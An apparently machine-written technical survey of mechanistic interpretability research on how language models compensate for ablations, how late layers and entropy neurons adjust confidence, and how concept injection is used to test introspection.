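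McGrath and colleagues measured the response over the whole dataset by adding up the changes in direct effect at all layers after the ablated one. In the middle layers, the two kinds of response together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Repair was incomplete on average at every layer past layer 13. The downstream response was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response across prompts. This doesn't mean that the model recovered 92% of its score.

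The kind of response also changed with depth. Much of it came from attention after ablations in the earlier layers, but after ablations at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs that had been suppressing the top token. The compensation at that depth was therefore mostly a weakening of this suppression, with little sign that another layer took over the missing computation.

Other researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates, so dropout cannot be necessary for the effect. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, and so favor robust models, but they did not test this.

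### Repair by individual neurons

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect with finer ablations, replacing the output of single attention heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary training text in several model families. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

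Part of the repair came from a few MLP neurons. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 10, the second-to-last layer, and inspected the final MLP. The neuron that restored the most typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, even though the MLP as a whole usually raised it. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in its layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the selected tokens.

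The neurons involved differed between prompts. No neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where the Pythia head's repair was strongest. Freezing one fixed set of neurons would therefore miss much of the compensation.

### Repair through the final normalisation

Some repair needs no response from any attention head or MLP. Let S be the divisor of the final normalisation in the intact run and S′ the divisor after the ablation. If a token's logit was ℓ and the ablated component's direct contribution changes by d, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by

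Δℓ = (S/S′ − 1)ℓ + (S/S′)d

as long as everything else stays the same. Suppose ℓ = 15, d = −0.5 and the ablation shrinks the divisor slightly, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the direct effect.

The divisor tends to shrink because a component's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges what is left. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's own output had also been raising it.

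Across many layers and models, the rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or fixing the divisor at its intact value. Fixing the divisor keeps zero ablation available, which matters because in the earlier threshold model only zero ablation revealed a late layer that added the same amount on every prompt.

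Rescaling multiplies all the logits by nearly the same factor, so it can restore the size of a score but not, by itself, an answer that the ablation has changed. It mainly affects the model's confidence, which entropy neurons also adjust through the normalisation.

### Released suppression and backup heads

Work from 2026 measures these contributions separately. Much of it uses indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Some heads copy "Mary" to the output, and later copy-suppression heads lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict.

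Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the copying heads and split the result exactly:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution removed, H is the loss that reaches the output, R is the suppression released, B is the net change in all the remaining heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest copying heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression (R) accounted for 0.32 of this and the remaining heads and MLPs (B) for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the normalisation (N).

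Repair was weaker in larger models. When ablation removed a contribution of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored all of it, while Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38. In the intact run, copy-suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model had more suppression to reduce after the ablation.

Gupta and colleagues then froze the responding heads at their outputs from the intact model to see how much the model's output depended on their response. The table gives the results in logits; a negative loss means the score rose after the ablation.

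| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with backup and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 410M model, an ordinary ablation would have made the copying heads appear to contribute nothing. When the removed contribution was 0.5 logits, released suppression accounted for about two-thirds of that model's repair. In the 12B model, freezing the backup heads increased the loss by 0.30, although the net response of the attention heads had been only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing responses in different heads may partly cancel, but they have not tested this. The trend with model size comes from one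 narrow task, so it may not hold for other behaviours.

Backup heads are best understood in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the model's three main copying heads, and the score fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing those eight at their intact outputs lowered the score by a further 0.57, so their response caused part of the recovery. When Gong and colleagues also fixed the normalisation divisors, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling cannot be the main explanation for that growth.

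Backup heads are easy to miss because their effect depends on whether the main heads are working. Suppose the score is 2 if either of two heads is active and 0 if neither is. Ablating one head doesn't change the score while the other is active, but turning that head on when both are off raises the score by 2. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the difference between these two effects, here −2, an interaction effect, and found that negative interactions hide the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Interactions can also make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small reduced the score by 3.68 logits, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit did.

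Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like self-repair is a counterweight that already operates in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually moved the activations of these core neurons towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, instead of deleting the neurons. The dose λ is 1 at the original value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite value.

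A component that takes over only in an emergency should stay flat until the signal drops far enough, then rise. A counterweight should change steadily with λ. Ahmad and colleagues describe the contribution of a later direction as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

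On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation each perturb the model by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 reinforcing directions is less general, because the researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures are compatible because moving one or two neurons between two natural values may shorten the residual stream less than removing a whole head's output does.

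Other evidence also suggests that cancellation is routine. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that adjacent layers in intact models partly reverse each other in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between their outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. GPT-2 and Phi were the exceptions, though *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) finds the same cancellation in Phi-3-mini after subtracting each layer's shared component.

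Some behaviours have no ready backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that each of four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, then repeated the search on what remained. It found no strong, compact replacement in any of them. The search could have missed a backup spread over many weak connections, but the result is a reason not to assume self-repair whenever an ablation has a small effect.

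### Why depth matters

Only later components can compensate for an ablation within a single prediction, so layers in the last third of a network differ in how much compensation is possible. Layer 23 of the 32-layer Chinchilla model is in that third, but the eight or nine layers after it were enough to produce the strong MLP response that McGrath and colleagues measured. A null result from ablating such a layer may well be due to self-repair. The very last layers had direct effects but almost no indirect ones.

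When the last attention layer is ablated, only the MLP after it and the final normalisation can compensate. In Pythia, only the normalisation can, because attention and MLP in the same layer run in parallel. When the last MLP is ablated, only the normalisation can compensate in any case. Ablating part of the last layer's output while holding the normalisation's divisor fixed therefore measures the direct effect without any compensation.

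If the result is still null, self-repair can't be the reason, so one of the other explanations must apply, such as incomplete removal or a shift too small to change the answer. Two findings above also weaken self-repair as a default explanation for null results near the output. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers cancel each other most strongly in the first two-thirds of the network, and in Gupta and colleagues' task the larger models repaired less.

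### Recovery over later tokens

The argument from depth applies only to a single predicted token. When a model writes a reply, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next and passes through every layer. Earlier layers can therefore compensate, a few tokens later, even for a disturbance in the last layer.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of recovery in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered Llama-3.3-70B while it explained everyday topics by adding a direction for an unrelated feature to the residual stream at layer 33 of 80 on every generated token. In one example, the question was about probability and the feature was about body positions. The reply began with standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, even though the steering continued.

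The model restarted in this way in 7.4% of steered replies, and the new attempt was better than the first in 3.8%. Four smaller models did this in less than 1% of replies. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses any silent return to the topic.

Much of the recovery came from the model reading its own text. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginnings of off-topic replies. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and about 95% of those restarts succeeded, whereas the steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases and about half succeeded. The off-topic words alone could trigger a correction, and continued steering made correction harder.

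On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement after the restart. On a relevance scale from 0 to 100, steered text scored 8.7 with no on-topic text before it and 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage written without steering. Text that followed a natural correction scored 54.5. The rest of the improvement may come from the wording of the correction or from internal components that the correction activates.

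There is some evidence that internal components contribute to self-correction. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. The rate of successful recoveries was 4.2% when random features of similar activity were ablated instead.

McKenzie and colleagues steered a middle layer rather than ablating a late one, so these rates can't be applied to late ablations. But they do show why the choice of measurement matters. If a study scores complete replies, a behaviour may appear to survive ablation because the model corrected a bad start. Scoring the next token on fixed text rules this out, because the model's output under ablation is never fed back to it as input.

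### Which component is responsible?

McGrath and colleagues left open which attention layer is responsible for an answer when one layer produces it in the intact model and another produces it after an ablation.

Ablation studies usually rely on a counterfactual test, in which a component caused the output if the output would have been different without it. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this test fails when a second cause would have produced the same result, and counts backup heads and the Hydra effect among such cases. If one stone breaks a window just before another would have hit it, the first stone caused the break even though the window would have broken anyway. By the same reasoning, the component that produces the answer in the intact model is its cause, even if another component substitutes for it after ablation and the output stays the same.

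Released suppression needs a different analysis. Mueller retells a philosophers' example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Similarly, when a late MLP fully cancels an earlier component, the output depends on the MLP and the MLP depends on that component, but removing the component leaves the output unchanged. The component is therefore not the source of the output, however large its direct effect.

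Gong and colleagues take a third position, arguing that responsibility shifts after a failure and that a full explanation has to describe the shift. This seems right for anyone who wants to predict what an intervention will do. A developer who deletes a direction to stop a harmful behaviour needs to know about backup components, and ablating them together with the main components is one way to find them. But a backup that becomes active only after the deletion doesn't explain how the intact model reached its answer.

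The ablated run alone can be misleading about counterweights, the neurons that oppose the core neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, a neuron at layer 38 of 42 opposed the intact model's verdict, with a contribution of −2.1. As Ahmad and colleagues increasingly reversed the core neurons' signal, its contribution rose to +3.9 in favour of the original verdict. The neuron opposed the core neurons throughout, but the reversal had changed which verdict they supported. Seen only in the disturbed model, it looks like a backup source of the answer.

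## What late layers add to the output

Self-repair happens only after a researcher has damaged the model. Removing entire late layers and seeing which abilities disappear is the crudest way to find out what those layers contribute to an undamaged model.

### Removing whole layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from open models with 32 to 80 layers. A block that hardly changes the residual stream should be dispensable. To find such a block, they compared the vector x^(l) that enters layer l with the vector that enters layer l + n, at the last token of a text:

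d = (1/π) arccos( x^(l) · x^(l+n) / (‖x^(l)‖ ‖x^(l+n)‖) )

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0.5 means they are at right angles. The researchers chose the block of n layers with the smallest average distance, removed it and connected the layers on either side. They then repaired the join with a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary web text, a step they call healing.

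They tested the shortened models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem-solving with four options per question. Accuracy stayed roughly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Removing layers from the second-to-last backwards worked nearly as well after healing. They had to keep the last layer because it changes the residual stream much more than its neighbours do.

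Other measures worsened after far fewer layers were removed. The model's loss on web text, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, rose smoothly as more layers were removed. Accuracy fell with any amount of pruning on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store most of the knowledge, while deeper ones matter for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

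During the fine-tuning used for healing, the remaining layers may learn to do some of what the removed layers did. A good MMLU score after healing therefore shows that a model can do the task without the removed layers, but not that the intact model did not use them.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by not fine-tuning. They deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original top-token accuracy. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and changing the final layers also did more damage than changing the middle ones.

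Lad and colleagues propose that inference has four stages:

1. In *detokenization*, the early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. In *feature engineering*, the model builds up information about meaning, which probes can read increasingly well, but makes little progress towards predicting the next token.
3. In *prediction ensembling*, from about the midpoint, many components together turn this information into plausible next tokens.
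4. In *residual sharpening*, the final layers suppress what no longer fits and narrow the distribution.

The evidence for the last two stages comes partly from the direct effects of MLP neurons on the logits. Lad and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if it strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron if it strongly lowers the logits of a few. Prediction neurons appear near the midpoint and are densest at about 85% of the model's depth. After that, suppression neurons outnumber them, which is consistent with McGrath and colleagues' finding that some late MLPs have a suppressing effect.

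The stages describe averages over many components, so they do not show what any single late component does. Suppression neurons, for example, may do more than regulate the output, because making particular tokens less likely in particular contexts helps determine which token the model predicts. When Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing", the most accurate single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model itself.

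### Layers that mathematics depends on

Although most single layers are expendable, some tasks depend heavily on particular layers. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tests Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) by setting all the attention and MLP weights to zero in one layer at a time. On two sets of mathematics problems, removing one critical layer lowered accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10–30%.

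With layers numbered from 0, the critical layer in Qwen was 23, in the last third of the network, while the critical layers in Llama were 15 and 18, near the middle. Mathematics therefore does not always depend on late layers. Nepal and colleagues found the same critical layers in versions of each model trained with instruction tuning, distillation from a stronger model, or reinforcement learning, which suggests that pretraining had fixed their positions.

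*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing a layer by scoring only the first answer token on 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6". In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a layer near the middle caused large drops in accuracy and in the correct token's log-probability, so failure to sustain long solutions can't fully explain the damage. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing layer 23 of 28 also led to many more unbalanced parentheses in code, although the text remained fluent.

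These results clearly show that the layer is necessary, but they don't show what it does. A layer contains thousands of neurons and often dozens of attention heads, so removing it removes any sources, regulators and readouts in it at the same time. Even in the arithmetic case, the layer could be calculating the sum or passing the numbers to a later layer.

Shrestha and colleagues also found a late layer that seems to play a more regulatory role. When they removed layer 24 of 32 from Mistral-7B, measures of repetition rose sharply but task performance did not fall. The model gave a valid answer and then kept writing, so it evidently relied on that layer to stop at the right point.

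The method of choosing layers matters too. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) proves that a layer can turn the residual vector by an arbitrarily small angle and still be essential, because later layers can amplify that change. In the 32-layer model OLMo, removing layer 16 lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets, although the layer was rated as unimportant by cosine similarity.

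They then repeated the comparison by Gromov and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, but removed layers in order of their measured effect on accuracy. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers. The earlier finding that any pruning lowers accuracy on this test therefore depended partly on which layers the cosine measure selected.

A layer can also help with one task and hinder another. Removing layer 23 of 32 from Mistral-7B raised accuracy by about 25% on a mathematics dataset and lowered it by about 6% on a programming one.

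### Multiple choice and open generation

Deleting the same layers can look harmless or severe depending on how researchers score the answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* and tested the models on MMLU in several ways. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when they compared the probabilities of the given options, but removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops when the model had to write its answer.

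Multiple-choice scoring is easier than open generation because the correct answer only has to score higher than the other options. In open generation, its first token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, and the model then has to continue correctly.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this difference on individual questions in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B from across the network, rather than deleting whole layers. On about 28% of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model still selected the correct option but no longer wrote the correct answer. In these cases, the correct answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 out of 151,936 tokens.

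Pruning mostly moved correct answers from first place to just below it, rather than removing them. When the model always chose its top token, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. But the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten random samples hardly changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%.

Removing whole layers can do more lasting damage. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) gave pruned models up to 2,048 attempts at each mathematics problem and 512 at each programming problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. After they removed half the layers, the share of problems solved fell to 9.4% of its original level for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 5.4% for GLM-4.7-Flash. With 30% of its layers removed, the Qwen model solved 3 of 30 competition problems, compared with 29 before. If correct answers had dropped only a few ranks, this many attempts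 should have recovered more of them.

This doesn't isolate the late layers, because Song and Zheng chose layers by their effect on loss and removed many at once. They also didn't fine-tune the models afterward. Shrestha and colleagues did fine-tune their pruned models, and the difference between formats remained. After they removed a quarter of the layers, one Llama model recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tests that required it to write an answer.

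Open generation is a better test of whether late layers matter, but it doesn't explain why they do. Song, Wang and colleagues found that removing certain individual heads from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, the last of its 36 layers, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 points, and they call these reasoning heads. But only the same layer's MLP, the final normalisation and the unembedding come after these heads, so they can pass an intermediate result to the rest of the network only by influencing the next written token. They may be readouts, which every written step of a solution needs even if other layers do the reasoning.

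### A late correction of confidence

Some late layers change how probable the top answer is after the choice of answer has settled. The relevant property is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. The usual measure groups N answers into bins B_m by confidence and averages the mismatch:

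ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

ECE stands for expected calibration error. If a model is 90% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, its ECE is 0.2.

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) after every layer of several models on MMLU. They used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate residual stream, as if the network ended there. In Phi-2, whose layers run from 0 to 31, accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell, so the last few layers barely changed accuracy but improved calibration. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B showed similar patterns.

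Joshi and colleagues tested whether they could produce this correction directly. They took the change that each of the last three layers made to Phi-2's residual stream, scaled each change to length one, and averaged them to get a single direction. Adding a small multiple of this direction to the stream lowered ECE without reducing accuracy, even on datasets not used to compute it. Similar directions did not work in Mistral or Llama-2.

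A matched random control is especially important for this kind of test. Adding almost any direction lengthens the residual vector, and the normalisation then shrinks the logits. This shrinkage alone can improve the calibration of an overconfident model.

The late correction also appears outside MMLU. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) asked three models whether news articles were real or fake and found the same rise and fall in ECE in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, the 32-layer Llama-3-8B reached 86.9% accuracy with an ECE of only 0.016.

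But the correction depended on the article's style. Singh and colleagues also used versions in which a language model had rewritten fake stories in the style of reputable newspapers and real ones in the style of tabloids. Under the most damaging rewrites, Llama's accuracy on that dataset fell to 37.1%, worse than guessing, while confidence under such attacks stayed near 95%. The late layers therefore respond to something that does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct.

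Late layers can also make calibration worse. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families in many languages. In English, calibration improved steadily up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse. At the final layer, Llama 3's expected calibration error averaged 23.1% in other languages, compared with 4.6% in English.

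The steady improvement in English does not necessarily contradict the temporary overconfidence that Joshi and colleagues found, because the studies used different measures. Joshi and colleagues used each layer's top token and its probability, while Zhou and colleagues used the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer. An intermediate layer can be overconfident in its own top token while giving the final answer too little probability.

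It is also unclear whether the late layers respond specifically to uncertainty. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens, on five models and twelve datasets. The final token's probability changed in a largely similar way across layers whether the output was certain or uncertain. This result fits a broad late adjustment better than a process that begins only when the model is unsure.

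A confidence rating that a model states in words is part of the content of its output. The rating originates near the middle of the network, and late layers may affect only how the model expresses it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in an answer it had already given. Steering changed the rating most at layers 21–25 when applied just after the answer, and at layers 30–35 when applied just before the rating. Copying activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the rating. These activations also predicted ratings better than the answer's token probabilities did. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that calibration training works by improving the late conversion of an existing signal into a stated rating.

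### Entropy neurons

The logit lens shows that confidence changes in the last layers, but not how. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified one mechanism in the final MLP, which relies on what they call entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are and is zero when one token has all the probability.

An entropy neuron lowers confidence in four steps:

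1. It becomes active and adds a long vector to the residual stream.
2. This vector lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero, so it barely changes any token's score directly.
3. The vector lengthens the residual stream, which increases the divisor of the final normalisation.
4. Dividing by the larger number shrinks all the logits by the same factor, which makes the probabilities more even.

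The unembedding of GPT-2 small converts 768 dimensions into 50,257 scores, so it is surprising that about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the scores. A singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly a matrix scales them, revealed these directions, which Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to it. These neurons kept large weights even though training penalises them, which suggests that the neurons are useful.

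For example, suppose the residual vector has length 3, has no component in the null space and gives tokens A, B and C logits of 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 that lies in the null space and is therefore at right angles to the residual vector. The new length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The divisor also grows by a factor of 5/3, which multiplies every logit by 3/5.

| | Neuron inactive | Neuron active |
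|---|---|---|
| Logits of A, B, C | 4, 2, 0 | 2.4, 1.2, 0 |
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 71.8%, 21.6%, 6.5% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Loss if A is correct | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Loss if C is correct | 4.14 | 2.73 |

The neuron leaves A as the top token but makes the model less confident in it. This slightly increases the loss when A is correct and greatly reduces it when C is correct, so the neuron works as a hedge. Stolfo and colleagues observed this pattern in a strong entropy neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small (layer 11, counting from 0).

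They tested the mechanism by comparing two effects of mean ablation. Let x be the final residual vector, n_i the activation of neuron i, n̄_i its average activation and w_i its output weights. The ablated vector is

x⁻ⁱ = x + (n̄_i − n_i) w_i

Let c(x) be x after subtracting the average of its coordinates, a step that GPT-2's normalisation includes, and let S(x) be the divisor. Let W be the unembedding and L the loss. If we leave out the normalisation's learned scale and shift, the total effect and the direct effect are

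TE(i) = average of | L(W c(x) / S(x)) − L(W c(x⁻ⁱ) / S(x⁻ⁱ)) |

DE(i) = average of | L(W c(x) / S(x)) − L(W c(x⁻ⁱ) / S(x)) |

The total effect (TE) and direct effect (DE) differ only in the last divisor, which the direct effect holds at its value before ablation. The share of the total effect that depends on the normalisation is therefore 1 − DE/TE. In the three-token example, if ablation sets the neuron to zero, it leaves the logits unchanged when the divisor is fixed, so the direct effect is 0 and the share is 1.

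Stolfo and colleagues measured the total and direct effects over 25,600 tokens. The two did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons in GPT-2 small. The total effect was much larger than the direct effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

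Repeated text is a good case study because the model can predict it with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and found that several entropy neurons in GPT-2 small changed their activity during the second copy. When the researchers stopped the strongest of these neurons from rising above its average activity in the first copy, the entropy of the model's output fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence.

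The prediction itself came from induction heads in layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 small, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Disabling three of these heads brought the entropy neuron's activity close to its level in the first copy. The heads therefore also influence the neuron, which regulates confidence in their prediction.

### Token frequency neurons

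The same study found neurons that change the model's confidence by moving its prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text. These frequencies are a sensible default when the context gives little guidance. Pythia-410M's predictions were closer to them when the entropy of those predictions was higher.

For each token, the relevant direction v contains the logarithm of the token's frequency minus the average of these logarithms across the vocabulary. Adding a positive multiple of v to the logits raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones.

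Suppose A is the rarest of the three tokens, B is about 2.7 times as common as A, and C is about 2.7 times as common as B. Then v = (−1, 0, 1). Adding v once to the original logits changes (4, 2, 0) to (3, 2, 1), and A's probability falls from 86.7% to 66.5%. Adding it three times gives (1, 2, 3), and C becomes the top token. Unlike shrinking all the logits by the same factor, a large enough shift along the frequency direction can therefore change the top token.

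To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues again compared total and direct effects. This time, the direct effect held the logits' component along v at its intact value. If ℓ is the vector of intact logits and ℓ⁻ⁱ the vector after ablation, the corrected logits are

ℓ̃⁻ⁱ = ℓ⁻ⁱ + ((ℓ · v − ℓ⁻ⁱ · v) / ‖v‖²) v

For a token frequency neuron, this correction removes much of the ablation's effect on the loss.

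One example in the last layer of Pythia-410M (layer 23, numbered from 0) unexpectedly moves the prediction closer to the true token frequencies by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, so suppressing them corrects the excess.

### Measurements that detect changes in confidence

If an entropy neuron only rescales the logits, the order of the tokens stays the same. Ablating it therefore doesn't change top-token accuracy, scores on multiple-choice tests with single-token options, or the output of greedy decoding, which always takes the top token. Judging by accuracy alone, the layers after 26 in Phi-2 would have seemed to add almost nothing.

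Random sampling can reveal the entropy neuron's effect. In the three-token example, the chance of choosing A ten times in a row falls from 24% to about 4% when the neuron is active. A study that samples long replies could therefore record a large behavioural change from a component that never changes the top token.

Measuring only the direct effect also hides entropy neurons, because they work through the divisor, which this measurement holds fixed. Fixing the divisor, as Rushing and Nanda suggested, is still the right choice for finding which token a component favours. Comparing results with the divisor fixed and free avoids having to choose between the two methods.

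Entropy is the most direct measure of the change, but it doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. Loss does, but averaging can hide the effect. The neuron raises loss slightly when A is correct and lowers it much more when C is correct. If A is correct in about 88% of cases and C in the rest, these changes cancel and average loss stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by averaging the absolute changes. Separating the cases where the model is right from those where it is wrong also shows the direction of each effect.

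ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, but it too can miss a shift in confidence. If A is correct 79% of the time, the neuron changes the model from about 8 points overconfident to 7 points underconfident, and ECE barely changes. Reporting average confidence alongside ECE would show the drop.

Mean ablation would miss a constant contribution to the length of the residual vector, but zero ablation would detect it. The same was true of the constant contribution in the earlier threshold model.

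A confidence regulator can also be necessary for a visible behaviour. Suppose an application withholds any answer with a probability below 75%. With the entropy neuron active, answer A has a probability of 71.8%, so the application withholds it. Ablating the neuron raises the probability to 86.7%, and the application gives the answer.

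## Late features that hold a behaviour back

A late component can hold a behaviour back by promoting the model's default response. One example comes from experiments on whether language models detect changes to their own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the task with Anthropic's Claude models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) then traced the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers (0 to 61).

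Macar and colleagues computed a vector for each of 500 concepts, such as bread or justice. For bread, they took the residual stream at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average for 100 unrelated words. They told the model that a researcher would inject a thought into its network on half the trials. They then added four times the concept vector at layer 37 and asked whether the model detected anything. A second language model judged the replies.

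Gemma reported an injection on about 38% of the injected trials and on none of the clean ones. The rate on injected trials varied widely by concept, from 100% for "garlic" to zero for "silk".

A vector for bread can directly make the word "bread" more likely, which could explain how the model names the concept. The "Yes" needs a different explanation, because nothing about bread suggests an injection.

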